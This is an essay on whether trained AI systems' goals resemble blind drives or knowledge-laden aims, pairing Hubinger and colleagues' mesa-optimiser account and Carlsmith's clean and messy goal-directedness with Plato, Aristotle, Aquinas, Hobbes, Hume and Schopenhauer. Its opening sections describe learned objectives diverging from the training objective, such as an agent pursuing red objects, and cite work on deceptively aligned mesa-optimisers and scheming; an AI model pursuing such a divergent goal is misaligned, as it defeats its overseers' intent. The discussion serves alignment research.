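# Do trained AI systems have blind drives or intelligent goals?

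## What are the two pictures of a trained system's goals?

Machine learning produces computer programs without anyone writing out their behaviour by hand. Engineers choose a measure of success, such as the share of games won or photographs labelled correctly. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program, usually a neural network with a very large number of numerical settings, until it scores well. The engineers know what they measured, but they cannot easily tell what the network does internally to score well. Some trained networks behave as though they had goals, reaching the same end by different routes and finding ways round obstacles.

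If a trained network has a goal, there are two pictures of what that goal is like. In the first, the goal is a drive, a bare push towards something, and a separate, general-purpose intelligence works out how to satisfy it. Arthur Schopenhauer's nineteenth-century account of a blind will served by the intellect is similar. In the second, the goal itself includes a good deal of know-how and judgement, and removing it would damage the system's intelligence.

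### How training selects a system

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. The learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy can be as simple as a table of situations and responses, or it can involve a long computation.

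Reward is a poor guide from one moment to the next. If a chess program receives a reward only when it wins, almost every move brings no reward, even though some positions are better than others. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward they can expect from a given situation. Some also have a planner, a part or process that works out actions by predicting their consequences. An agent without a planner can still play decent chess, in roughly the way a strong human player sees a good move at a glance.

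Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was shaped to do from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies and picks those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its inner workings, and its behaviour alone can mislead. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses. One calculates the best move from the rules each time, and the other looks its move up in a table. They play identically until somebody reverses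 the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone.

A learning algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of the network. It selects among them by a measure called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the agent's expected total reward. Sometimes the network the algorithm finds is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"); it is also called a learned optimiser. Its mesa-objective is the objective it uses in its own search. They caution that the network as a whole runs this search, rather than a smaller agent inside it.

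Training need not produce a network that searches. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by searching. But chess has far too many positions for a network to store an answer to each. The paper gives a rough argument for why variety favours search, based on simplifications acknowledged as questionable. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The learning algorithm must divide its effort in tuning fixed responses among all N, while a network that searches as it runs can put all its search effort into the current situation. As N grows, search therefore does increasingly well compared with fixed responses.

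Why might the mesa-objective differ from the base objective? The learning algorithm scores what the network does and never inspects what the network is trying to do. Hubinger and colleagues write this as a pair of nested choices:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

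Here θ is the network's settings, π is a policy, and E is the expected (average) score. The first expression describes training, which keeps the settings whose policy does best on the base objective. The second describes the network, which follows whatever policy does best on its own objective, the mesa-objective (the formula assumes that it searches perfectly). The mesa-objective affects training only through the policy it produces, so two networks with different mesa-objectives but the same behaviour get the same score.

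An agent might learn to find its way through mazes to a door when every door in training is red. During training, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent with the second objective will competently head for the furniture. Richer training data would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that seeks button presses and one that seeks lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so a learning algorithm that scores only their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

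Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and were confident that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, knew of no full example of a learned optimiser. His nearest example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but DeepMind had written parts of it by hand. Both judgements predate today's systems by years.

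### Hunger and the fridge

Both texts use animals as their example of an existing learned optimiser. Alexander writes that evolution at first installed behaviours directly. An insect might carry the rule that anything with a red dot on its back is a female of its species, and so would try to mate with the Japanese flag. More complicated animals instead got drives, such as hunger and lust, and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. Alexander, for example, inherited hunger, but he worked out that he could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

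On the obvious reading of this story, all the intelligence is in the man rather than in his hunger. He knows what a fridge is and remembers what he left in it, while the hunger would be the same if he lived by a river and had to catch fish. The example then fits the first picture, in which a simple drive pushes the man to act and he uses his intelligence to satisfy it.

An example from Hubinger and colleagues suggests a different answer. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out, from the evidence available to early humans, that eating, making friends and avoiding injury all serve that end. Such a child would learn not to stub its toe only by realising that a hurt toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Real children don't need to make this calculation because pain already matters to them. Over many generations, natural selection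 settled which things are worth caring about, and each newborn inherits the results as wants. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation, meaning that a process outside the agent does part of the reasoning in advance and stores the conclusion in the agent's objective.

So whether hunger contains any strategy depends on the goal you measure it against. It is a rather good condensed strategy for leaving descendants, but it gives no help in finding cheese. The conclusion stored in a drive can also become outdated, as happened with the desire for sex, which no longer reliably led to reproduction once people had the contraceptive pill.

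The paper acknowledges that the comparison with evolution would not survive close scrutiny. Natural selection shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, whereas a learning algorithm directly sets the individual values inside a network. Because DNA can carry only limited information, natural selection may favour short, general drives over detailed instructions. A learning algorithm does not necessarily face the same pressure to the same degree.

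### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a useful modern version of the two pictures. A system with clean goal-directedness has two separate parts, a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to reason from ends to means. If training changes what is in the slot, the same engine pursues the new goal. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is easiest to imagine in such a system.

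A system with messy goal-directedness has no separate slot that holds its goal. Its goal-directed behavior emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in particular circumstances, and an observer would struggle to sort them into final goals, intermediate goals, skills and beliefs. To give such a system a different goal, training might have to change its habits of attention and its tastes as well as whatever looks like the goal.

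Carlsmith says the distinction is not fully clear even to him, and he treats it as a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through an arbitrary new task, often adequately at the first attempt, which suggests an engine that can pursue many different goals. But people also reach into a cookie jar as they walk past, without having decided to. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform a colleague who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same instincts would misfire in another market. A mess of such instincts has the advantage when a system must act quickly in a familiar setting, while a reasoning engine is better suited to succeeding across many settings.

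One of Carlsmith's cases challenges the clean picture, in which goals and abilities are separate. Two men of equal ability apply for work on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred does not care about the animals or the money and simply loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror will slow him down however hard he tries. The case shows that goals and abilities can mix, but not how often they do. It is an intuition about two imaginary people, and Carlsmith himself points to spies who do good work for governments they despise.

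Goals can also be messy without being intelligent, because each of the tendencies that make them up may be rather stupid. William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the higher animals have more instincts than the lower ones, and that these often conflict, as when the same bait arouses both greed and suspicion. The animal hesitates and seems to deliberate because its impulses block one another. Anyone who defends the second picture therefore has to show that the learned tendencies contain knowledge of how to succeed, as the trader's do, and not only that there are many of them.

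An observer who identifies a clean system's goal can predict its behavior in situations unlike any in its training, because the system will do whatever it calculates will serve that goal. In a messy system, the tendencies that together looked like a goal during training may no longer work toward the same end in a new situation, in which case the observer can predict much less from the apparent goal.

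### Four senses of "blind"

People who call a drive blind may mean any of four things, and a drive can fit one description without fitting the others.

A drive is blind to its object when the animal or system that has it does not represent what the drive leads to. James began with a similar definition of instinct, as action that produces certain ends without foresight of them. His example is a fly that lays her eggs when she finds the one leaf or bit of dung that prompts her to do so. She does not need to know anything about the future maggot or what it will eat.

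Blindness to a drive's origin is different, and educated adults have it too. James observed that hardly anyone at dinner thinks about the usefulness of eating; people eat because the food tastes good and makes them want more. Learning why a drive exists doesn't necessarily change it. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, but knowing this does not make him want as many descendants as possible.

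A drive can also be blind to means, containing no information about how to satisfy it. A visitor to an unfamiliar town can be thirsty without knowing where to find water. Psychologists once built a general theory on this idea. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, describes drive in this sense as "an engine but not a steering gear". Hebb had earlier given up the notion of drive because nerve cells fire without outside stimulation. He took it up again when physiologists described a system in the brain stem that wakes the whole cortex without directing it. He acknowledged difficulties with the theory. Some theorists had allowed each drive a little low-level steering of its own. Young chimpanzees reared in a nursery were also terrified of strangers, though they had never had occasion to connect a strange face with pain, so their fear seems to have come with its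 target already specified.

Last, a drive is blind to reasons when reflection and argument cannot revise it. The standard example is a passenger who sincerely believes the plane is safe but is still frightened. This kind of blindness comes in degrees. *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that emotions usually change when beliefs do, and that beliefs can be as stubborn as any fear. Overruling a drive is also different from revising it. James held that reason by itself cannot inhibit an impulse, though it can call up a contrary one. A frightened passenger who boards anyway to see her daughter has overruled her fear, but the fear is as strong as before.

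Even in ordinary cases, a drive can be blind in one sense but not in another. A hen sitting on her first nest may have no idea what will follow. On her second, James argued, she must have some expectation of chicks, so her drive is no longer blind to its object, though she still does not know why hens brood. A fly does not foresee the maggot, but its urge directs it very precisely to the right place for its eggs, so the drive is blind to its object yet well supplied with means. Human hunger is nearly the reverse. The diner pictures the meal in advance, but on the engine theory, the hunger itself contributes nothing to the cooking.

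A learned optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, cannot be wholly blind to its object, because it compares its options by an objective that it represents. But it may easily be blind to its origin. The agent that seeks red things need not know that its makers cared about doors, and if it found out, nothing in its objective would give it a reason to change course. The definition does not settle the other two senses of blindness, which concern how much knowledge of means training builds into the objective itself and whether a system that reflects on its objective could revise it.

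## Can an appetite reason? Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas

In the *Republic*, Plato asks whether we learn, get angry and crave food or sex with the whole soul, or with a different part for each. The Greek word for soul covers both what we call the mind and whatever makes a body alive. Socrates, the dialogue's main speaker, argues for three parts: reason, appetite, and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. Appetite looks the most like a blind drive, but Plato describes it in one place as a brute craving and in another as a lover of money, and scholars still disagree about how clever he thought it was.

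### Thirst and money

The argument for separate parts, in Book IV, rests on the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. A man who stands still and waves his arms does not violate this principle, because one part of him is at rest while another moves. Socrates then considers a thirsty man who refuses to drink. The man wants to drink and is averse to drinking at the same moment, so he must have at least two parts, one that urges him to drink and one that holds him back. Reasoning holds him back, while the urge comes from the state he is in and drives him towards the drink like a beast.

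This argument works only if thirst is very simple. If thirst were a desire for good drink, a man who learned that the water was bad might stop wanting it, and there would be no conflict to explain. Socrates warns his companion Glaucon that someone may object that everyone desires good things, so thirst must be for good drink. He replies that thirst in itself is a desire for drink, not for hot or cold drink, much or little drink, or good or bad drink. A thirsty man who is also hot will want a cold drink, but he wants it cold because he is hot. Thirst of this kind is blind to means, since it includes nothing about how to get a drink.

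An appetite can also persist when a person judges that they should not act on it. Socrates tells of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them. He was disgusted with himself and covered his face, but eventually ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and cursed his eyes for enjoying the sight. Plato uses the story to separate spirit from appetite. Christopher Bobonich argues in *Agency in Plato's Republic* that it also shows a man acting against his own judgement of what is best, because Leontius's reason must have condemned the act throughout.

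So far appetite seems stupid and stubborn, but later in Book IV Socrates calls it by nature insatiable for wealth, and in Book IX Plato explains why. Appetite takes too many forms to have a single name, so he names it after its strongest desires, for food, drink and sex. He also calls it money-loving, because people generally use money to satisfy such desires. People aren't born wanting money, so if appetite loves money because it buys food, appetite seems to have worked out that one thing is a means to another.

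### Bobonich against Lorenz

Hendrik Lorenz, a historian of ancient philosophy, thinks that appetite does not reason its way to wanting money. In his encyclopedia entry *Ancient Theories of Soul*, he suggests that people who grow up in a society with money become attached to it through habit, until appetite desires money simply because the thought of getting it is pleasant. Money's usefulness explains how people come to desire it, but appetite need not know that money is useful. Book VIII of the *Republic* gives him a little support, since Plato writes there that when a city honours wealth, men who used to love victory and honour become lovers of money.

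Lorenz also has more general reasons, set out in a 2008 review of his book *The Brute Within*. Plato never says outright that appetite reasons about means, and such reasoning looks like the job of the part he calls reason. An appetite that reasoned about means would also raise a problem under Plato's principle of opposites. Erginel (2013) illustrates this in *How Smart is the Appetitive Part of the Soul?*, though he takes the other side. Suppose a smoker's appetite wants a cigarette and therefore wants to walk to the shop, but the night is so cold that the same appetite is averse to walking anywhere. One part then has opposite attitudes to the same thing, so by Plato's principle it must really be two parts.

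Bobonich defends the view that appetite is much more like an agent, with beliefs about means and some idea of its own good. He uses "reasoning" in a modest sense. For example, a thirsty person sees a Coke machine, believes that a dollar will produce a Coke, and comes to want to put in a dollar. Some philosophers would not call this reasoning, because it ends in a desire rather than a belief, but Bobonich does, as is usual in writing about the *Republic*.

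Erginel finds the explanation from habit too weak. Greek children also heard stories in praise of justice, but far fewer of them came to take an appetitive pleasure in justice than in money. People also acquire a taste for cheating on taxes, though nobody praises it. James Wilberding proposes that appetite comes to associate having money with the pleasures that follow. Erginel replies that spending money is closer to those pleasures than having it, so association ought to produce a love of spending. Association also needs repetition, yet a man may feel tempted to cheat on his taxes after merely hearing how well it pays. Similarly, someone who has never heard of the stock market may want shares as soon as he learns what they are worth.

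The hardest case for Lorenz is the smoker, who has decided that it is best not to smoke but finds herself working out how to get cigarettes and feeling a pull towards the shop. If reason wanted her to go, it would be divided, because it also opposes the trip. If appetite wanted her to go, it would want something as a means. Lorenz answers that no part of her wants to go to the shop. Her appetite wants only to smoke, and it has access to a representation of the whole sequence, in which she walks to the shop, buys a packet and smokes. It can follow the sequence without understanding that the walk is a means to the cigarette. Lorenz gets the idea from a later dialogue, the *Philebus*, where Plato compares the soul to a book in which a scribe writes and a painter illustrates the writing. On Lorenz's reading, reason can deal with the text, while appetite has access to the pictures.

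Bobonich attacks the details of this account. He asks whether she would still set off on a dry day if it was raining on the walk she remembers, and why she stays at home when she knows that the shop is closed. She may also remember flying across the country and buying cigarettes in an airport gift shop, and an appetite with no notion of means has no basis for preferring the shop round the corner. If the shop will close before she can walk there, she could drive, but if she has never driven there, she has no remembered sequence to follow. Erginel asks where the picture of the way to the shop comes from, and why reason would supply it to appetite if reason disapproves of the cigarette.

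These are good objections to Lorenz's theory of smokers, but weaker evidence about Plato, who may not have noticed the problem. The most direct evidence for Bobonich is a passage in Book VIII about the oligarchic man, a miser who behaves honestly where his reputation is at stake. He holds down his bad desires by compulsion and fear, and Plato remarks that he does not persuade them that it is better to refrain. Bobonich argues that criticising him for this would be pointless if nobody could persuade such desires. Charles Kahn objects that the miser never tried, so the passage does not show whether persuasion would have worked. Joshua Wilburn thinks that even a virtuous person can only force or frighten her appetites.

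Even if Bobonich is right, the persuasion he describes is limited. Appetite may learn from reason that a loaf is spoiled and stop wanting that loaf, though it still wants bread. It may learn that a smaller meal is healthier and come to want a smaller meal. In both cases the new information redirects the desire without changing its general aim. Bobonich thinks that little or no persuasion is possible with the desires Plato calls unnecessary, such as those for unrestrained eating and sex. Even people who are just could not argue these desires away, and they have few of them only because of how their elders trained them in childhood.

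Plato's theory is also less useful if appetite can reason. He divided the soul into parts to explain inner conflict. If each part has its own beliefs, desires and plans, it can also be in conflict and will need parts of its own. Erginel cites Julia Annas's reply that the parts are simpler than the whole person, so the division stops. Bobonich thinks no interpretation avoids the risk of endless division in every case.

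If appetite can plan, he must also say what distinguishes reason. He answers that reason can think with concepts that go beyond anything the senses provide, as in mathematics and philosophy. It also loves truth and cares for the whole soul, whereas appetite cares only for itself. This is a demanding standard, and Plato may have wanted one. Glaucon remarks that some people never come to share in reason and that most do so late, which would be odd if reason were just the ability to work out how to get a drink. On this reading, an appetite can be cunning without grasping whether what it wants is worth having.

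The passage about money fits either interpretation. Lorenz makes better sense of Book IV, where Socrates calls appetite unreasoning, although Bobonich points out that Plato never explains the word there. Bobonich gives a more believable account of how people pursue what they crave, but his case depends a good deal on assuming that Plato would have wanted a believable account.

### Aristotle on desire and choice

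Plato's student Aristotle kept the three kinds of desire but gave up the three parts of the soul. In *On the Movement of Animals* he compares action to an argument of a kind that later writers called the practical syllogism. One premise states something to be pursued, another states a relevant fact, and the conclusion is the action. In his shortest example, appetite supplies the premise "I must drink", and perception, imagination or thought supplies "this is drink". The animal drinks at once. In a longer example, a man needs a covering, a cloak is a covering, and so he must make a cloak. He reasons back from the cloak to the first thing he can do, and does it.

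Appetite contributes no more information about where to find drink here than it did in Book IV of the *Republic*. But it cannot move the animal on its own. Something has to present the water as drink, and if the water is out of sight, something has to present it in its absence. Aristotle gives this work to *phantasia*, usually translated as "imagination", which retains what the animal has perceived and can bring it back. A sponge can recoil from a painful touch without imagining anything. An animal that sets off to find food must have some prospect in view, and Lorenz concludes, according to the review of *The Brute Within*, that such behaviour is neither rational nor blind. The animal is aware of a goal but does not grasp why one thing is a means to another. (Grubs are awkward for this account, because they crawl about with apparent purpose although Aristotle seems to deny them imagination.)

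Jessica Moss, in *Aristotle on the Apparent Good* (2012), gives imagination a still larger role. On her reading, taking pleasure in something one perceives is already a basic way of finding it good. Imagination preserves this appearance of goodness, and good or bad habits shape which things appear good. A desire is then more than a bare impulse, because it includes an evaluation of something as worth pursuing, but that evaluation doesn't include a way for the animal to get it.

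On Moss's related reading of Plato, appetite and spirit accept whatever appears to the senses and cannot question it. Bobonich objects that the spirit of a Greek soldier who saw the Persian army from far away would then gloat over an enemy it took to be the size of ants. This objection has less force against Aristotle because he separates how a thing appears from what a person believes. He observes that the sun looks a foot across even to people who are sure it is larger than the inhabited earth.

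Human beings can also deliberate. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes choice as "desiderative thought or thinking desire". A doctor who wants to heal a patient works out what would produce health until she reaches something she can do now, such as giving a particular drug. She then wants to give the drug, but only because she has reasoned her way to it, so this desire is strategy-laden in a way that thirst is not. Aristotle says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, so the end seems to stay outside the reasoning, though some later readers think he also allows deliberation to specify what the end consists in.

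Because reasoning about means does not supply the end, a person can reason well in pursuit of a bad one. Aristotle considers a weak-willed man who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, which is a great evil for him. Aristotle refuses to call this good deliberation, even though the calculation was correct. In this case skill in finding means can serve good or bad ends, much as in the picture of an intelligence serving a blind drive.

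The weak-willed man also suggests a simpler account of the smoker, in which her reason works out how to get to the shop and her appetite supplies the end. Neither Lorenz nor Bobonich can easily let Plato say this, because her reason would then both desire the trip and oppose it, which would divide reason. Aristotle can say it more easily. On Lorenz's account, as the review of *The Brute Within* reports it, Aristotle places the conflict between desires in the whole embodied person, so he doesn't need a new part of the soul for every conflict. But this still leaves Erginel's question of why her reason would draw up a plan that it condemns.

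Appetites need not stay opposed to reason. Kamtekar (2006) notes that modern philosophers find much to like in Aristotle's view of virtue, in which the emotions and appetites come to "speak with the same voice as reason" rather than merely being overridden by it. It is less clear how they come to agree. Lorenz thinks that spirit can share reason's outlook and follow its commands by something like reasoning, while reason can steer appetite only through pleasure and pain. If so, appetite may be directed at the right things without any understanding of why they are right.

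### Aquinas and the hound at the crossroads

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted much of this account and sorted appetites by the kind of knowledge that guides them. Natural appetite is the tendency of fire to rise or of a stone to fall. The stone knows nothing, and Aquinas holds that the knowledge guiding it belongs to God, who made it. Sensory appetite follows what an animal perceives. Rational appetite, or the will, follows what the intellect judges to be good. In the *Summa Theologiae* he says that the will naturally aims at the good in general, leaving open which particular goods to pursue. Sensory appetite naturally aims at particular things, so an animal with only sensory appetite cannot choose.

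Aquinas still thinks animals perceive more than sensory qualities. He credits them with an "estimative power", a capacity to perceive things as harmful or useful without reasoning about them. A sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives an enemy, even if it has never met a wolf before and nothing about the wolf's colour or shape is painful. A bird collects straw because it perceives something useful for a nest, though the straw gives its senses no special pleasure. The animal therefore knows what helps or harms it through perception, before it has any desire to flee or collect.

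Some animal behavior looks much more like reasoning. Among the objections to his view, Aquinas includes a story that ancient writers told about a hound following a stag. The hound comes to a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs at the first road and then the second, and finds no scent on either. It then runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned that the stag must have taken one of the three roads and had not taken the first two.

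Aquinas replies that order in a thing's movements can come from whatever set it moving. An arrow flies straight to the target as if it could reason, because an archer who can reason aimed it. The orderly movements of clocks and other machines likewise come from the people who made them. He compares God's making of natural things to human making of machines, and so credits the hound's apparent cleverness to God. He argues that animals do not reason or choose, since all animals of one nature always act in the same way.

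The arrow and the clock are different cases, though. An arrow carries no instructions, so it misses if the target moves after the shot. A clock's parts are arranged so that it keeps time after the clockmaker has left. The hound does more than either, because its route depends on where it finds the scent. Crediting all three to a maker explains where their order came from, but not how much of that order is now inside each thing or what the thing can do with it.

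The fact that a creature got a skill from someone else cannot show that the skill isn't its own. A pupil who has learned long division from a teacher still does her own sums. Aquinas compares all natural things to products of God's art, and human beings are natural things. He believes God gave them their reason. If an outside origin were enough to make a skill somebody else's, God would be doing their reasoning for them, and Aquinas does not conclude that.

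The remaining argument is that animals of one kind always act alike. It is a better argument, because a creature that responds the same way whatever the circumstances is probably not judging them. But it does not fit dogs very well, since they learn from handlers and experience, and some are better trackers than others. Acting alike does not rule out reasoning either. Everyone who can multiply gives the same answer to seven times eight, and good logicians at the crossroads would all take the third road.

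Aquinas is still right that orderly behaviour need not come from understanding the order. The hound may have only a habit of sniffing at roads in turn and running down whichever is left. At this crossroads, that habit produces the same behaviour as an argument by elimination. Bobonich's questions about the smoker would help to tell the two apart. Would the hound still run down the third road if it could see a high wall blocking it? Would it use the same method, without practice, to find a ball under one of three boxes? A hound that adjusted in such cases would have some grasp of how its actions bear on its goal, wherever it got that grasp.

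Aquinas allows for something between a clockwork mechanism and a rational chooser. He says elsewhere in the *Summa* that animals have an imperfect knowledge of ends. They perceive what they are after and pursue it willingly, but they do not think of it as an end or compare ways of reaching it. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* builds on these remarks to credit animals with non-rational forms of intention, deliberation and choice, directed at a limited range of goods in their surroundings. It also argues that Aquinas's account should be supplemented by an explanation of how animals become attuned to those surroundings as they develop. On this view, the hound's skill is its own because it depends on the hound's nose and on what the hound has learned, though the hound cannot consider whether the stag is worth chasing.

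## Is the will blind and the intellect its servant? From Hobbes to Nietzsche

Aquinas's definition of the will as a rational appetite became common in European universities. Thomas Hobbes rejected it in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that a person's will is the last appetite before an action and that animals have wills too. David Hume later described the intellect as a servant of the passions, and Arthur Schopenhauer described it as a servant of the will, while Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel gave reason a larger role. Friedrich Nietzsche agreed that the intellect is a servant, but he thought the drives it serves also interpret the world.

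### Hobbes and the last appetite

For Hobbes, an appetite is the beginning of a movement. Before a man walks towards something, tiny motions inside his body already tend towards it, and in an aversion they tend away from it. Suppose he is deciding whether to cross a frozen river. He wants to get home, fears that the ice will break, hopes that it will hold, and then becomes afraid again. Hobbes calls this alternation deliberation. It ends when the man crosses or gives up the idea, and his will is the last appetite or aversion before that.

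Hobbes argues against the universities' definition of the will as a rational appetite. A voluntary act is one that proceeds from the will, so under that definition nobody could voluntarily act against reason, yet people do. Plato's Leontius, who ran up to the corpses while cursing his own eyes, acted voluntarily on Hobbes's account because wanting to look was his last appetite. His earlier wish to stay away was only an inclination. Aquinas's answer was that passion can corrupt a man's judgement for a moment, so that he chooses what then seems good to him. Hobbes therefore needs a case in which someone sees clearly that he should not do something while he is doing it.

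For Hobbes, thinking does not make the final decision but serves the desires. He compares thoughts to "scouts, and spies" that the desires send out to find the way to what they want. In the same chapter, he argues that some people are cleverer than others because they want things more. A man with no great passion for power, riches, knowledge or honour cannot have much imagination or judgement, because only desire keeps his thoughts moving steadily in one direction. So an intellect without any desire would hardly work at all.

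Thoughts can also change what a person decides to do, because Hobbes says that the appetites and aversions in deliberation arise from foreseeing the action's good and bad consequences. The man at the river becomes afraid because he notices that the ice is thin. His thoughts therefore influence which appetite comes last, although a thought alone never moves him.

Hobbes's theory has a weakness that recurs in Nietzsche. Hobbes identifies the will by looking at what the person did and naming the appetite that came just before. No action could count against his claim that the last appetite decides, because the appetite just before any action is by definition the last.

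### Hume on why a passion cannot be false

In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume gives the will an even smaller role. He defines it as the impression we feel when we knowingly begin a new movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. This feeling accompanies an action but does not choose it. Hume then asks what does move people to act. He argues that reason and passion cannot conflict, against the common view that a good person follows reason when they do.

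Hume argues that neither mathematical nor causal reasoning moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes and what he can buy. Reasoning about causes tells people what will lead to what, but they take no interest in a cause if they are indifferent to its effects. Elsewhere in the same part of the *Treatise*, Hume describes a prisoner who has no money or influence and finds his gaoler as much an obstacle as the walls, and who decides to work on the stone and iron instead. Hume uses the case to argue that human conduct is as regular as the behaviour of matter, but it also fits his theory of motivation. A prisoner who was content to stay could know just as much about gaolers and iron and would not try to escape.

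Hume then argues that if reasoning cannot produce an impulse, it cannot stop one either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse. He concludes that reason is, and ought to be, the slave of the passions.

Hume's other argument is that a passion cannot contradict reason because it doesn't represent anything. The belief that a bridge is sound represents the bridge, and it is false if the timbers are rotten. For Hume, being angry is just a condition a man is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Something can contradict reason only if it can be false, and it can be false only if it is a copy that may fail to match its original.

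People call some passions unreasonable, and Hume allows this in two cases. A passion may rest on the belief that something exists when it does not, as when a woman is terrified of a burglar but the noise she heard was the cat. Or a person may choose means that will not achieve the end, because he is wrong about causes and effects. Even then, Hume says, strictly speaking only the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. A passion that involves neither mistake cannot be called unreasonable at all. In his most famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. The orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about intelligence in general.

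The weak point in Hume's argument is the comparison with height. People are usually angry at someone and about something, but height isn't directed at anything. Hume says elsewhere in the *Treatise* that hatred always has another person as its object. He could reply that the anger is only a feeling and that an accompanying thought picks out the person. But then two people with the same feeling and different thoughts would have very different motives, so much of what makes anger a motive would lie outside the passion. A more modest argument keeps most of his conclusion. Even if a desire for rain represents rain, it is not false during a drought, because wanting rain is not the same as believing that it is raining. Most present-day Humean theories of desire take this approach.

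Hume also has to explain why people seem to experience a struggle between reason and passion. He answers that some passions, such as love of life and kindness to children, are calm. They can guide a person for years while causing so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. On this account, Plato's thirsty man who refuses to drink would have a calm concern for his health and a violent desire for water.

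Hume is less convincing when he says that passions give way as soon as a person sees the mistake behind them. This is often true of desires. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it is not. But fear can persist. Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume describes a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles although he knows he cannot fall. Hume plausibly blames the man's imagination.

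### Schopenhauer's bird and his blind man

Hume's passions belong to creatures with minds, but Schopenhauer extended the will to everything in *The World as Will and Idea* (1818, also translated as *The World as Will and Representation*). He accepted Kant's view that we know things as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves, but he thought each of us has one way around this limit. I can see my arm move, as anyone else can, but I also know the movement from inside as something I will. Schopenhauer inferred that the rest of nature has the same inner side. Aquinas had held that God's knowledge guides a falling stone, whereas Schopenhauer thought the stone's fall and a man's ambition express a single will that nobody's knowledge guides.

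One's own body is a single case and thin evidence about the whole universe, but Schopenhauer's observations about animals do not depend on it. In section 23 he considers a one-year-old bird that builds a nest without any idea of the eggs it is for. A young spider likewise has no idea of flies when it spins its first web. He also cites the larva of the stag beetle, which gnaws a hole in wood before it changes into an adult. A male larva makes the hole twice as big as a female does, leaving space for horns that it does not yet have. Such animals are conscious, and the bird presumably sees the twigs it picks up, but Schopenhauer claims that knowledge accompanies what they do without guiding it.

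Schopenhauer returned to the subject in a second volume, published in 1844. Its chapter *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness* describes the will as a person's true nature and as unconscious in itself. Consciousness, he argues, depends on the intellect, which is a function of the brain. He calls the brain a sort of parasite on the rest of the organism, though one that serves it by managing its dealings with the outside world. He writes that the best comparison for the will and the intellect is a strong blind man carrying a sighted lame man on his shoulders.

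The chapter supports this with much everyday evidence. Thinking tires people, as lifting things does, but wanting things does not. Mistakes in people's accounts tend to be in their own favour, even when they don't mean to cheat. A man may also think he is indifferent to a plan of his, because he has a scruple about it and it may not be possible anyway. Then he hears that it can be done, and he is astonished at how delighted he is. His intellect had to find out what he wanted, much as it would find out what a stranger wanted.

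The mistakes in the accounts show that the intellect is a servant, and they suggest that it is not a neutral one, because what someone wants affects the answers he gets. Tiredness is weaker evidence, because a man's heart does not tire as his arms do, and that does not mean the heart is in charge.

Schopenhauer's two main examples describe different kinds of blindness. The bird lacks the end but has the means: it has no idea of eggs, yet it builds a good nest. The blind man in the comparison has plenty of strength and lacks the means, since he cannot see the road and needs someone to direct him. In an animal that acts on instinct, therefore, Schopenhauer's will is not blind to means, because the skill comes with the drive. In human beings, who have few ready-made skills of this sort, it is blind to means and the intellect has to find the way. (The comparison also flatters the will. A blind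 man can understand "turn left", which an unconscious will presumably cannot.)

In the other three senses, Schopenhauer thinks the will is blind more or less throughout. It is blind to its object in people as well as in the bird. He grants that a man can usually say what he wants at the moment, but not why he wants anything at all, and he thinks that willing as a whole has no final aim. The will is also blind to its origin, as he argues in the case of love. And it is nearly blind to reasons, since he holds that a person's character never changes and that new information only redirects it. Someone greedy for pleasure may pursue it through fraud. If he comes to believe in a paradise full of pleasures, he may pursue it by giving alms and going on pilgrimage instead.

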